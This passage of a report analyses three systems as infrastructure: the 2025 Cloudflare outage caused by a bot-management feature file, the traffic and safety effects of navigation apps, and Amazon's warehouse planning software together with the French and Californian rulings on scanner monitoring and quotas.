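| 11:28 | Visitors to customers' sites start getting errors |
| 11:31 | An automated test detects the problem |
| 13:05 | Engineers switch two affected services to an older proxy, which reduces the impact |
| 13:37 | Engineers are confident that the feature file is the trigger |
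| 14:24 | Engineers stop the production of new feature files |
| 14:30 | A correct file reaches the whole network, and most traffic recovers |
| 17:06 | All services work normally |

(Prince's summary puts the first failures at 11:20, eight minutes earlier than the detailed timeline.)

Engineers took about two hours to identify the file, partly because the network kept recovering. Cloudflare was updating the database cluster gradually, and the query ran every five minutes, producing a bad file on an updated server and a good file on one not yet updated. The network monitoring company ThousandEyes saw the pattern from outside. Its *Cloudflare Outage Analysis* (2025) describes how the same test of the same service could succeed at 11:35, fail at 11:40 and succeed again at 11:45. Internal faults rarely clear up by themselves, so engineers suspected that someone was attacking the network in waves.

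Cloudflare had other reasons to suspect an attack. Its status page also went down, although it ran on another company's equipment and shared nothing with Cloudflare's network. This turned out to be a coincidence. Cloudflare had also recently faced a series of very large attacks that flood a network with traffic. The suspicion was reasonable but wrong, and outsiders had a similar idea. The IET (2025), a British engineering institution, cited early reports of an unexpected surge in traffic.

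Engineers normally release a change gradually to limit the damage if something is wrong with it. This precaution did not help here, because each file went to the whole network at once, even if it came from the only updated server. The gradual release also made the fault look like an attack.

### What the public noticed

Chapman (2025) reported in *Cloudflare outage impacts thousands, disrupts transit systems, ChatGPT, X and more* that the outage affected ChatGPT, the game *League of Legends* and New Jersey's public transport system. Many of Cloudflare's customers couldn't log in to change their settings, because the login page used a Cloudflare bot-detection tool that had also failed.

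Some customers redirected their traffic around Cloudflare. The social network X did so at around 13:40, and ThousandEyes found that the network delay for a test in Tokyo rose from 1.2 to 112 milliseconds because the data travelled much further. Redirecting traffic also left these customers without Cloudflare's bot filtering. Krebs on Security (2025), a security news site, published questions for them to ask afterwards, including who had approved the emergency changes and whether anyone planned to undo them.

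The outage only partly fits Star and Ruhleder's claim that infrastructure becomes visible when it breaks down. Visitors could read on the error page that the failure was in Cloudflare's network, so millions of people may have learned the company's name. But nothing on the page indicated that a bot filter was involved, let alone a machine-learning model. Visitors blocked on the old proxy had even less information, because a block looks like the website's own decision.

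### Was this a failure of an AI system?

In the outage Prince's post-mortem describes, the system around the model failed. The query supplied a bad file, and the proxy could not handle it. The post-mortem reports no wrong predictions by the model, such as a score of 5 for a human visitor when the inputs were correct. The zeros on the old proxy meant that the model had made no prediction.

There is still a good case for calling the outage an AI failure. A model needs its inputs and the program that runs it, and the feature file existed only to serve the model. The limit the proxy hit was on machine-learning features. An automated system for recognising bots also treated people as bots when the old proxy's score of zero shut them out of websites, and the effect on them was the same whether the zero was a prediction or a placeholder.

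Cloudflare's own descriptions have moved in this direction. TahawulTech's *Cloudflare apologises for the recent service outage* (2025) reported that, on the day, the company blamed a configuration file for handling threat traffic that "triggered a crash". By May 2026, Cloudflare (2026) was calling the same event "a failed rollout of our Bot Management detection machine learning classifier". That wording is a little misleading, since the post-mortem mentions only a routine refresh of the file, not a new model. Someone searching for AI failures would find the later description and could easily miss the earlier one.

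The case against blaming the model for the November outage is that any program can crash on a file it doesn't expect, so the model explains very little about why this one did. Cloudflare had another outage on 5 December 2025, when its network failed for about 25 minutes for 28% of the applications behind it. Engineers had changed a security tool to protect customers from a flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. Cloudflare's account of the trigger involves no machine learning, yet the company found the same weakness in both outages: code that assumed its inputs would always be valid.

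Both arguments are sound, because one concerns the cause of the outage and the other concerns what failed. The cause was an ordinary software fault, and an engineer who wants to prevent another should look at how programs handle bad files. The system that failed was still an AI system, if that term includes the parts a model needs to work. Whether incident databases and laws count the outage depends on their own definitions.

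### What an accuracy audit would have missed

An auditor checking the model's accuracy would collect requests from known humans and known bots and compare them with the model's scores. The model could have passed this test on the morning of the outage, and in the afternoon too if the auditor had run the model separately with a correct feature file.

A useful audit would also have examined where the feature file came from, what assumptions the query relied on, and whether websites could stay online without a bot score. One simple test would have been to give a spare copy of the proxy a file with 201 features and see what happened. The auditor could have done this without knowing anything about machine learning or predicting the change in database permissions.

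That change would also have been easy to overlook in a review of material changes. Nobody had edited the model, and the team responsible for the database had no obvious reason to think about bots. ESMA's definition for trading algorithms covers any modification that may alter an algorithm's behaviour, so it would include this change. But to apply it, someone would have had to know that the feature file depended on what that database user could see.

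Accuracy still matters. Suppose a website gets a million human requests a day, evenly spread, and blocks 1% of them by mistake, or 10,000 a day. A complete failure lasting three hours would block 125,000 requests and be far more noticeable, but over a year the everyday mistakes would add up to 3.65 million. An audit of the surrounding system would miss these everyday mistakes.

Everyday mistakes are also harder to see from outside. Gundelach et al. studied automated tools that researchers use to measure the web, and found that some blocks are hard to tell apart from ordinary server errors. People whom the filter blocks by mistake may have the same difficulty. The accuracy test also has to be repeated, because Cloudflare now retrains the model more often for customers who allow automatic updates. The company advises customers to review their rules periodically, since the scores can shift.

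### Cloudflare's repairs

In the post-mortem, Prince said Cloudflare would check its own configuration files as strictly as files from users. It would also add more switches for turning features off across the network, stop error reports from overloading its machines, and review how each part of the proxy handles errors.

A broader plan, "Code Orange: Fail Small", followed in December. Cloudflare already released new software in stages, starting with its own employees, and could reverse a release automatically if something went wrong. It had not done this for configuration changes, which reached the whole network within seconds. Prince had written in November that distributing the feature file rapidly was critical because attackers change their tactics quickly. A month later, the company planned to release such changes gradually too, and described near-instant release as rarely necessary.

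Cloudflare reported in May 2026 that it had completed the work. It now releases most internal configuration changes in stages, with automatic checks. If the proxy can't read a new feature file, it should keep using the old one. If there is no old file, it should let traffic through without the usual bot detection. A site under attack from bots would then lose some of its protection, but Cloudflare considers that much better than taking the site offline.

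The company also wrote mandatory engineering rules. One of them forbids almost all of its code from using the instruction that crashed the proxy. AI tools check new code against the rules and flag possible violations for people to review. Part of the protection against another outage is therefore an AI system that itself needs testing.

All this is Cloudflare's own assessment. The company says that a repeat of the November fault would now affect only a small percentage of traffic before the system detected it. Its report describes an April 2026 drill in which more than 200 staff practised getting emergency access to their tools, but it describes no exercise in which engineers deliberately released a faulty feature file.

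### How governments responded

The British government treated the outage as a matter of cyber resilience and did not mention AI in either of two answers to Parliament. In the written answer *Internet* (2025), the technology minister Kanishka Narayan said that the outage had disrupted some online government services, but that the government knew of no disruption to critical national infrastructure. He said officials were discussing it with Cloudflare, and he pointed to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government had introduced six days before the outage. In a follow-up answer, *Electronic Government* (2025), he added that government services already had to follow a framework covering system failures as well as attacks.

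EU law has a rule that fits the event well, because it is based on loss of service and makes no reference to the cause. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2690* (2024) defines which incidents are significant enough that content delivery networks and other digital services must report them to the authorities. Advisera's *Article 9* sets out that an incident at a content delivery network is significant if the network is completely unavailable for more than 30 minutes, or if availability is limited for more than an hour for over 5% of its EU users or over a million of them, whichever number is smaller. An outage that stopped most of Cloudflare's core traffic for about three hours very probably qualified.

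The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act also lets financial regulators directly oversee technology companies that they designate as critical to the financial sector. They published a list of 19 such providers on the day of the outage, though not in response to it. ESMA's *List of designated CTPPs* (2025) includes Amazon, Google and Microsoft companies, but not Cloudflare.

The regulators chose which providers to designate partly by using inventories in which banks and other financial firms record the technology providers that support their important functions. Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025), a law firm's commentary, notes that some providers left off the regulators' list arguably meet the criteria, and cites the outage that day as a reminder of how many companies a service can depend on. A bank may rely on Cloudflare only because one of its suppliers does. Morgan Lewis suggests that regulators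 could still examine such companies indirectly, by checking how the designated providers manage their subcontractors.

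## Road navigation: harms spread too thinly for any driver to notice

A navigation app can slow traffic while working exactly as designed. Unlike the millions of people interrupted at once by Cloudflare's outage, drivers see no error page. The app looks for a good route for the person who asked, and it doesn't normally count the few seconds their car adds to everyone else's journey.

### How an app predicts times and chooses routes

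A navigation service stores the road network as a graph of road segments connected at junctions. Each segment has a weight, such as its expected travel time, and a search algorithm finds the route with the lowest total. The search is conventional optimisation software. Machine learning is used mainly to estimate the weights and the arrival time shown to the driver.

In *ETA Prediction with Graph Neural Networks in Google Maps* (2021), Google researchers Derrow-Pinion, She and colleagues describe a model the company had put into service to predict arrival times. Earlier models had used linear regression, a simple statistical method, to estimate the time for each road segment separately. The new model was a graph neural network, which passes information between connected segments, so a jam at one junction can change the prediction for the roads leading to it. It worked on chains of about 20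 segments, using speeds from the past half-hour and averages for the same time of the week.

For each chain, the model predicted the travel time for a driver entering now and for drivers entering 10, 20, 30 and 60 minutes later. Suppose a driver needs 8 minutes to cross the first chain, and the model predicts that crossing the second will take 4 minutes if the driver enters it now and 5 minutes if the driver enters it in 10 minutes. The service interpolates between the two predictions and adds 4.8 minutes. In Sydney, the model made badly wrong arrival times more than 40% less common. Another system proposed the route.

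Google later used machine learning to choose routes as well. *World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps* (Barnes, 2023) describes a method that starts with the routes people have driven and works out which scores for the road segments would make those routes the best choices. Google calculates the scores in advance, and an ordinary search then finds the route with the highest total. The share of trips in which the driver's route exactly matched the suggested one rose by 16% for cars and 24% for two-wheelers, relative to the previous system. The technical paper, *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes, Abueg and colleagues, 2023), calls this an improvement in "route quality", which here means agreement with drivers and takes no input from the people who live along the route.

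Google Maps also offers fuel-efficient routes, which rely on AI models of how much energy a vehicle will use (Arora and Kuznetsov, 2025, *Introducing Mobility AI*). But it still plans these routes for one vehicle at a time. In July 2026, two Google engineers wrote that all the top navigation products choose routes for individual vehicles, and that optimising routes for the whole network was "not yet present" (Arora and Kreidieh, 2026, *The power of collaboration*).

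### Two roads and 1,400 drivers

Suppose 1,000 drivers leave a city by motorway in the same hour, while 400 local drivers use a residential street that runs beside it. The motorway takes 20 minutes and the street takes 14, but the motorway drivers don't know about the street. Each car that switches from the motorway to the street shortens the trip by 0.6 seconds for everyone still on the motorway and lengthens it by 3 seconds for everyone already on the street.

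An app now tells one motorway driver about the street, and she saves almost 6 minutes. The other 999 motorway drivers save about 10 minutes between them. The 400 local drivers lose 3 seconds each, too little for any of them to notice, but 20 minutes in total. Across all 1,400 drivers, the net loss is about 4 minutes.

The app keeps recommending the street as long as it is faster. After 100 drivers have switched, both roads take 19 minutes and nobody can save time by changing roads. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium.

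| | Before the app | After 100 drivers switch |
|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 1,000 drivers, 20 minutes each | 900 drivers, 19 minutes each |
| Residential street | 400 drivers, 14 minutes each | 500 drivers, 19 minutes each |
| Total driving time | 25,600 minutes | 26,600 minutes |

The motorway drivers, including those who switched, have each gained a minute, and the local drivers have each lost five. Every recommendation was correct when the app made it. An auditor who compared predicted with actual arrival times could find the app perfectly accurate, even though total driving time had risen by 1,000 minutes.

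The result depends on the number of local drivers. With only 100, the same diversion would have saved 500 minutes overall. But the table leaves out noise, fumes and danger to pedestrians. City Monitor cites UK research finding that, per vehicle mile, pedestrians are 17% more likely to be killed or seriously injured on minor roads than on major ones.

On some road networks, a navigation app can delay every driver, including its own users. *The impact of information-aware routing on road traffic* (Cabannes, 2022), a doctoral thesis from the University of California, Berkeley, gives an example based on Braess's paradox, in which a shortcut draws so many drivers into the same bottlenecks that they all arrive later. In a second example, with different travel times, everyone arrives earlier.

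### Looking for the effect in real traffic

Cabannes also looked for this effect on the I-210 motorway near Los Angeles, where detectors in the road count cars. At one exit, rush-hour traffic leaving the motorway tripled between 2014 and 2017. From 2014 to 2015, journeys on the alternative routes became 20% slower, while motorway journeys took about as long as before. Cabannes considers navigation apps the likely cause. But the detectors cannot record where a car is going or whether its driver is using an app, so other changes in local traffic could explain part of the increase. Settling the question would require records of whole journeys, but Cabannes found too few available to measure the effect more widely. Google has such records, since it trains its route scores on them.

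Without journey records, outside researchers have relied heavily on simulation. *Negative Externalities of GPS-Enabled Applications* (Thai, Laurent and Bayen, 2017) modelled Los Angeles traffic on the assumption that app users take the fastest route and other drivers favour large roads. City Monitor reported from this group's work that about 75% of app users spent more than four minutes of each hour on local roads, while over 70% of other drivers spent less. That difference follows partly from the model's assumption about which roads drivers prefer. In another of Bayen's simulations, described by Route Fifty (2018), a motorway accident also left the exits and side streets congested when 20% of drivers used apps.

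In a more recent paper, *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services*, Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024) reached a different result about where the traffic goes. They estimated car journeys in Florence, Milan and Rome from GPS records and requested routes for those journeys from Google Maps, Bing Maps, Mapbox and TomTom. They then simulated the morning peak with different shares of drivers, from none to all, following one service's advice, and ran each case ten times.

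As more drivers followed navigation advice, their routes converged on fewer roads. In heavy traffic, carbon dioxide emissions fell when few drivers used a service, but in some cases the benefit shrank or reversed as more did. In Rome, heavy use of Bing Maps raised emissions by as much as 9% compared with no use. In Milan, Google Maps and the TomTom services cut emissions by 19 to 22% even when every driver used them. The traffic moved mostly onto motorways and main roads, which is better for residential streets but worse for people who live beside a main road.

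The Italian and Californian results may both be right. Cornacchia and colleagues requested routes for future dates, so the services based their routes on typical traffic, and on a typical day the main road is often the fastest. Residents tend to complain about diversions when the main road is jammed, and the simulated services could not react to a jam.

Google's own studies are more favourable. Cabannes, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying the sustainability impact of Google Maps*, simulated traffic in Salt Lake City and found that the app's users saved on average 6.5% of their travel time and 1.7% of their carbon dioxide emissions. But these are savings for the app's users, who also gain in the two-road example.

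The strongest evidence so far comes from a field experiment that Arora and Kreidieh reported in 2026. For six months in ten US cities, Google Maps used its normal routing on some days and a modified version on others. The modified version steered drivers away from about 100 congested road segments in each city when another route took a similar time. It changed fewer than 2% of observed trips. Speeds rose by about 2% on the targeted segments and by about 0.35% across all roads that gained or lost traffic.

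On a 20-minute journey, a 0.35% gain saves about four seconds. Drivers would not notice the improvement, and they had not noticed the delay under normal routing. Arora and Kreidieh estimate that across a city, the gain could save thousands of tonnes of greenhouse gases a year. The experiment also shows that it matters which roads traffic is diverted to. Spreading traffic helped here because Google chose alternatives of a similar road type, whereas the app in the two-road example sent motorway traffic down a residential street. Bayen and Cabannes worked with Google on the experiment, which would have been very hard to run without control of the app.

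People outside the car may notice the harm much sooner than drivers do. When traffic queues at Switzerland's Gotthard road tunnel, navigation systems send drivers through the villages in the valley, where the extra traffic blocks buses, deliveries and emergency vehicles. *Who Breathes the Detour?* (Zeiter, Riehl and Kouvelas, 2026) reports that over 3,000 people signed a petition for protection, and that the canton has since closed motorway ramps and lowered speeds on the motorway. The villagers are right about the blocked buses, but complaints about traffic do not measure air pollution. In the paper's simulation of air pollution in six villages, rerouting reduced residents' exposure to nitrogen dioxide in one of them.

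American towns have also altered their roads because they could not change the apps. Fremont, California, added stop signs and speed bumps, and Leonia, New Jersey, restricted a road to residents.

### Deaths at broken bridges

Some navigation failures are sudden and obvious. On the night of 30 September 2022, Philip Paxson was following Google Maps home through Hickory, North Carolina, when he drove off a bridge that had partly collapsed in 2013. He drowned. Barricades normally blocked the bridge, but Mahoning Matters, citing the State Highway Patrol, reported that they were missing that night after vandalism.

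Paxson's family sued Google for negligence in September 2023, claiming that the company knew the bridge had collapsed (Schoenbaum 2023, Associated Press). A resident had used the map's "suggest an edit" feature in September 2020 to warn that it was directing drivers over the bridge. According to Schoenbaum, Google confirmed by email that November that it had received the report and was reviewing the change. The family alleges that Google took no further action. Google expressed sympathy and said it was reviewing the lawsuit. *Lawsuit filed against Google, Private Road Owners* (2023), from the family's law firm, Saltz Mongeluzzi Bendesky, lists the road's owners as defendants too. The press reports include no court finding on who was liable.

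In November 2024, three men on their way to a wedding in the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh died when their car fell from an incomplete bridge into the Ramganga River. The Tribune's *Misled by GPS, car falls into river in UP's Bareilly; 3 dead* quotes a police officer saying that floods earlier that year had brought down the front part of the bridge. Police suspected that the navigation system had misled the driver, and the bridge had no warning signs.

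Police opened a case against four public works department engineers. Deccan Herald reported that the case also covered an unnamed Google Maps official, but according to India Weekly, police were investigating the official and had not yet added his name to their report. Such a report starts an investigation and does not establish guilt. Google said it would cooperate, according to Kerala Kaumudi's *Probe against Google Maps after car falls into river*.

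In both cases the likely fault was an outdated map, which still treated the bridge as passable. Even with a flawless travel-time model, the app would have recommended the route, because the model only estimates how long a road takes to drive if the road is there. Correcting the map does not require retraining the model.

However, map data and learned behaviour can interact. In Nottingham, England, Google had marked a road as private because of a large gate, and sent drivers on a longer detour. According to Barnes, the new method learned from people's trips that the gate was almost always open, and began recommending the road. This was an improvement, but the same method could be dangerous if it gave more weight to old trips than to a new closure. Nothing in the reports on either bridge suggests that this happened.

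Calling the whole service AI hides whether an error came from an old map or a bad prediction. After another car left the road in Uttar Pradesh, the incident monitor of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, classed Google Maps as an AI system. The OECD's *Family Injured After Google Maps Navigation Error Leads Car Into Canal* (2026), whose summary is AI-generated, refers to "AI-based navigation errors", which could mean either.

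Police and lawyers can start work the day after a bridge death because it has a time, a place and a victim. When traffic slows on a residential street, they have no broken part to examine and no wrong answer to trace. Star and Ruhleder observed that infrastructure becomes visible upon breakdown. Nothing has broken down here, so the harm can continue for years unless someone adds up the small delays or asks the people who live on the street.

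### Rules for navigation services

In *Effets collatéraux du développement de Waze sur le réseau secondaire*, Janvier, a French member of parliament, complained that Waze, a navigation app owned by Google, was clogging secondary roads. According to a document of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, France's transport code now prohibits "digital travel assistance services" from encouraging the mass use of secondary roads to relieve roads built for heavy traffic. The services must also show restrictions in low-emission zones, rank suggested routes by environmental impact and take account of restrictions on lorries.

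These duties are function-based, whereas a US law on government AI names map navigation as an example of a product it leaves out.

A decree of August 2022 added the details. Climate Change Laws of the World's *Decree No 2022-1119 relating to digital travel assistance services* (2022) gives Google Maps and Waze as examples of the services covered, and explains that they must tell users the greenhouse gases and air pollutants for each suggested route. On secondary roads, the decree requires only that services "s'efforcent", or endeavour, to suggest suitable routes, according to a later parliamentary question in the Assemblée nationale. A company could therefore argue that it had tried. The question included warnings from local authorities about the effects of navigation apps, so the decree had evidently not ended the problem.

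Enforcement looks unfinished. A draft *Decree on the arrangements for implementing Article L.1513-3 of the Transport Code* would have France's Transport Regulation Authority monitor navigation services and others, but it covers a separate set of duties on sharing road data, which apply EU regulations on traffic and road safety information. A companion draft from the Ministère de l'aménagement du territoire et de la décentralisation, *Décret relatif à la numérisation des données et informations de circulation*, would require traffic authorities and road managers to make the information they hold available in digital form, even if it now exists only on paper.

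Better road data could prevent some deaths at closed bridges if an authority has recorded the closure and the navigation company acts on it. In Hickory, the road was privately owned, and the family says Google had already received a warning. Data sharing would not help the residential street in the two-road example, because all the app's information was already correct.

A regulator could test the French rule on secondary roads from outside, much as Cornacchia and colleagues did, by requesting thousands of routes and counting how many leave the main road. It would have to make the requests during traffic jams, when diversions are most likely. It would also need cooperation from the companies, since that study had to leave out Waze and Apple Maps, which had no public interface. It would need the companies' own records to learn how many drivers had followed the advice.

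## Warehouse logistics: Amazon's planning software and the measurement of work

Amazon's planning software determines how much of each product to buy, which warehouse to keep it in and how to get it to the customer. Shoppers see little of this beyond a delivery date, but warehouse workers deal with the results all day. In France, workers' handheld scanners also timed their pauses. French regulators objected to the timing, although it was technically the simplest part of the chain.

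### From forecast to front door

Amazon's Supply Chain Optimization Technologies (SCOT) team runs much of the planning. Amazon Science's *Solving some of the largest, most complex operations problems* compares SCOT to a nervous system "quietly acting in the background", which is close to a definition of infrastructure. The team's software combines machine learning, mathematical optimisation and simulation.

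The chain starts with a forecast of how many customers will want each product. In 2008 Amazon made these forecasts with textbook statistics, according to Amazon Science's *The history of Amazon's forecasting algorithm*. This worked for products with steady sales but failed for new or highly seasonal ones, so the team kept adding components until the system was very hard to maintain. The team then switched to a random forest, a machine-learning method that combines many decision trees, and later to neural networks.

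The first neural networks did no better than the random forest. They improved greatly once the team trained them on "quantile loss", a measure of error that weights shortages and surpluses differently. Suppose running out of a kettle costs nine times as much as having one left over. The buyer then wants enough stock to meet demand nine times out of ten. If the model proposes 100 kettles and customers want 120, the error is 0.9 × 20, or 18. If customers want only 80, the error is 0.1 × 20, or 2. Because shortages count for more, training pushes the model towards higher stock levels. Amazon reports that the new network made forecasts 15 times more accurate, but does not say which measure of accuracy it used.

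The forecasts did the same job throughout, whether they came from a textbook formula or a neural network. (Guidance on the EU's AI Act leaves out the simplest demand forecasts, however much a warehouse relies on them.)

Optimisation software then uses the forecasts to decide how much stock to hold and where. Since 2020 it has planned for many products and several layers of warehouses together, allowing for uncertain demand, delivery times and capacity. Amazon first tested automated buying in randomised trials, in which staff could override the software but seldom did. When someone proposed fully automating whole product categories, a colleague predicted that "all hell will break loose". Amazon went ahead in about 2014 and, by its own account, had more products in stock at lower cost.

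In many warehouses, robots carry shelves of goods to the workers. *DeepFleet* (2025), a paper from Amazon Robotics, describes four machine-learning models that predict how these robots will move. The most accurate model predicts whether a single robot will move, turn, load, unload or wait, using data on that robot and the 30 robots, 100 floor locations and 100 objects nearest to it. Fixed rules then update the state of the floor, and the model uses the result to predict the next action.

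The researchers made these predictions 60 seconds ahead for seven warehouse floors that they had kept out of the training data. The best model's predicted paths were on average about 9 metres from the real ones, after an adjustment for differences in timing. Its estimate of the share of travel time that robots lost to congestion was off by 3.4% of the true value, so if the true share was 20%, the prediction would be about 19.3% or 20.7%.

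Amazon's learned model of its robot fleet gives a quick estimate of where traffic will build up. Amazon knows the rules its robots follow, so it could in principle simulate them instead. *Amazon builds first foundation model for multirobot coordination* explains that simulating a couple of thousand robots faster than real time would take too much computing power, because the fleet already uses all the available computing time to optimise its plans.

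How much DeepFleet controlled in 2025 is less clear. Amazon announced that it would coordinate the robots and improve their travel time by 10%. An Amazon Science article also gave a 10% gain and said that DeepFleet could already help assign tasks, but it also described assigning robots to specific tasks as a longer-term goal and predicting congestion as the first use. The paper tests only predictions, and applications for the warehouses were still in development. An inspector would need to know which description was right, because a wrong forecast of congestion does less damage if another program makes the final decision.

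The last stage is planning the delivery route. Ordering a van's stops is an optimisation problem, but experienced drivers often depart from the shortest route because they know about parking, gates and awkward streets. For a research competition in 2021, Amazon and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology released more than 9,000 routes that drivers had taken, and asked researchers to learn from them. The winning team, William Cook, Stephan Held and Keld Helsgaun, used a conventional route search and added penalties based on the drivers' habits. AWS's *Amazon Supply Chain and Fulfillment* describes another use of machine learning, a computer-vision system that helps drivers find the right parcel inside the van.

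| Stage | Main technique | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Demand forecast | Machine learning, formerly textbook statistics | A range of likely sales for each product |
| Stock placement | Optimisation, using the forecasts | How much to hold, and where |
| Robot movement | Planning algorithms, with DeepFleet's learned predictions | Robot tasks and paths |
| Delivery route | Optimisation, which can include habits learned from drivers | An order of stops |
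| Scanner alerts in France | Timing against fixed thresholds | A record of fast scans and pauses |

### What the scanners recorded

In November 2019 the CNIL, France's data protection authority, inspected two Amazon warehouses, at Lauwin-Planque and Montélimar. The inspections followed press articles about Amazon's practices, not a breakdown, and the CNIL also received complaints from employees. The two sites had 2,714 employees and over 3,000 temporary workers, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Minimised work surveillance exists under the GDPR*, a legal commentary on the decision that followed.

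The scanners gave each worker instructions and recorded every item as the worker received, stored, picked or packed it. Amazon calculated 43 indicators of quality from the scans, along with others for productivity and inactivity. CNIL's *Employee monitoring* (2024) singles out three indicators as illegal:

- "Stow Machine Gun" flagged an error when a worker storing items scanned one less than 1.25 seconds after the last.
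- "Idle time" flagged any period of ten minutes or more in which the scanner was inactive.
- "Latency under ten minutes" flagged gaps of between one and ten minutes. Amazon used it around breaks and at the start and end of shifts.

A program can produce all three by subtracting one time from another and comparing the result with a threshold. The calculation needs no machine learning, and an inspector can understand it in a minute. Suppose a worker stores an item at 10:00:00, scans another at 10:00:01 and then scans nothing until 10:12. The first gap triggers the Stow Machine Gun alert, and the second counts as idle time.

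The Stow Machine Gun flagged very short gaps between scans and, despite its name, did not push anyone to work faster. Amazon said such a gap probably means a mistake or a safety risk, because storing an item properly involves several actions. It said idle time was usually due to a technical fault, a worker who needed help, or too many unauthorised breaks. The scanner recorded only the gap, so a supervisor had to find out which explanation applied.

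Supervisors could look up each worker's data for the past 31 days. If someone built up too much idle time, or their weekly performance fell by more than 10% from the week before, Amazon sent an "awareness letter" to discuss retraining. The CNIL found that disciplinary sanctions sometimes followed these letters.

### Why the CNIL objected

The CNIL applied the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Under the GDPR, an employer can process information about identifiable people for its own "legitimate interest", but only if the processing is necessary for that interest and the workers' rights do not outweigh it. The employer must also limit the data to what it needs.

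The CNIL accepted that Amazon had good reasons to use scanners and to follow its stock closely. But it objected that Amazon already had many other real-time indicators for this, and that the three disputed ones monitored workers to the second and could require them to justify even a very short pause. It also considered 31 days of detailed records excessive, since supervisors can use live data to help struggling workers, and weekly totals are enough for planning teams or deciding who needs training.

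Amazon also committed smaller breaches. Until April 2020 it did not make sure that temporary workers received its privacy policy before the scanners collected their data. Its notices about video surveillance were incomplete, and several people shared one account with a weak password for the video software.

In December 2023, the CNIL fined Amazon France Logistique, the subsidiary that runs the warehouses, €32 million. It announced the fine on 23 January 2024. In setting the amount, it took into account that several thousand people had worked under continuous pressure and that the monitoring had given Amazon an advantage over competitors.

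Amazon disagreed with the decision, Insurance Journal (2024) reported, and appealed that March. It defended measuring idle time as a way to find and fix supply chain problems quickly. But according to SecurityWeek, it said it would switch off the Stow Machine Gun alert and raise the idle-time threshold from 10 to 30 minutes. It had also told the CNIL that it would cut the storage period to seven days.

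### The appeal

On 23 December 2025, the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, overturned much of the decision. ACA-Europe's digest of court rulings, *Aperçu des mois de décembre 2025 et janvier 2026* (2026), reports that the court found all three indicators lawful, because they did not go beyond what Amazon's legitimate interests required and did not intrude excessively on workers' privacy or their right to healthy and safe working conditions. But the court ruled that keeping the indicators for 31 days without distinguishing between their purposes was unlawful. It cut the fine to €15 million.

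According to the trade publication PPC Land, the court reasoned that the Stow Machine Gun indicator applied to only one of the four scanner tasks and set no required speed. Idle time covered only long gaps, and latency covered only the periods next to scheduled breaks. The court also found that Amazon had not shown why it needed to store each indicator for a full 31 days, and called the breach serious negligence.

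The CNIL and the court disagreed partly because the CNIL gave great weight to the monitoring's combined effect on someone who works with a scanner all day, while the court's reasons, as PPC Land reports them, concern the narrow scope of each indicator. Three narrow indicators can still leave a worker with few unrecorded pauses, so the CNIL's concern was reasonable, but the court's reading is now the law in France. Amazon is allowed to time the pauses but has to justify how long it keeps the results.

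This also changes what other regulators can take from the case. Wolters Kluwer's commentary, written before the appeal, expressed hope that the fine would lead Amazon to change its practices elsewhere in Europe. The part of the decision that survived supports storing data for less time and using weekly totals, but it gives little support for a ban on timing workers.

The GDPR applied to the scanners because they recorded what identifiable people did, so the CNIL did not have to decide whether the software was AI. The AI Act treats some AI used to monitor workers as high-risk, but a regulator relying on that category would first have to show that a timer with a fixed threshold was an AI system.

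### Pace and injuries in the United States

The French case was about privacy and did not examine whether the pace of work injured anyone. *The "Injury-Productivity Trade-off"*, published in December 2024 by the majority staff of a US Senate committee chaired by Bernie Sanders, examined that question. It drew on interviews with 135 workers, internal Amazon documents, and the injury figures the company files with the government.

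The report found that Amazon's warehouses recorded over 30% more injuries than the industry average in 2023, and that in each of the previous seven years, Amazon's workers were nearly twice as likely to be injured as workers in the rest of the industry. The first gap is smaller because the industry average includes Amazon, which is large enough for its own injuries to raise it.

A comparison between companies cannot show that speed caused the difference, because warehouses also vary in their equipment, their shifts and how carefully they report injuries. Amazon's internal studies examined speed more directly. Soteria, a project begun in 2020, found a link between the pace of work and injuries. Another, called Elderwand, found that the risk of back injury rose with the number of items a worker picked. According to the Senate report, concern for productivity led Amazon to decline changes that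 the teams had proposed.

Amazon rejected the report, saying it relied on outdated documents and unverifiable anecdotes. It also said that a later internal review had found Soteria's analysis unsound, and that the company's recorded injury rate in the United States had fallen by 28% since 2019. A falling rate can still be above average, so this figure does not contradict the committee's comparison. The dispute over Soteria is harder to settle without the underlying data, which Amazon holds.

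### California's quota law

California has regulated the pace of warehouse work directly since January 2022, under a law called AB 701. It defines a quota as a required speed or amount of work that a worker can be punished for missing, and it applies whether or not the employer uses AI to set the quota. Large warehouse employers must describe each quota to workers in writing, and may not enforce one that prevents workers from taking breaks or using the toilet. A worker who believes a quota has done this can ask for 90 days of their own speed data.

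In 2024 California's Labor Commissioner fined Amazon about $5.9 million, or $100 for each of 59,017 violations at two warehouses in Moreno Valley and Redlands. The commissioner's office found that Amazon had not given workers written notice of their quotas, as state law required. Amazon appealed, saying it had no fixed quotas and assessed workers partly by comparison with their colleagues. The commissioner responded that such a system was exactly what the law was meant to prevent.

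The dispute required a definition of a quota but not of AI. Amazon's argument has some merit if a quota must be a number set in advance. But a relative standard can be harder for a worker to meet than a fixed one, because the required speed depends on how fast everyone else works that week.

The French and Californian rules also treat the same records differently. The CNIL objected to Amazon's use of a month of detailed data because live data and weekly totals would have been enough, while California gives workers access to three months of data so they can challenge a quota. An employer could try to meet both concerns by showing supervisors only live data and weekly totals, and keeping detailed records only to give to workers who ask for their own.

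### The forecast behind the workload

Neither set of rules covers how the planning software determines the amount of work. Amazon says in a job advertisement that it uses its demand forecasts to order stock, place it and "establish labor plans for hundreds of warehouses". The forecasts can therefore affect how many people are working when the orders arrive.

Suppose the software predicts that workers at a warehouse will have to pick 100,000 items in a ten-hour shift. At 100 items per person per hour, the manager needs 100 workers. If customers order 120,000 items and nobody else comes in, each worker has to pick 120 an hour to finish on time. Amazon could instead call in more staff, move orders to another warehouse or deliver late, so workers do not necessarily have to speed up when the forecast is too low. Someone has to choose between these options, and the scanner data record only how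 the workers performed after that choice.

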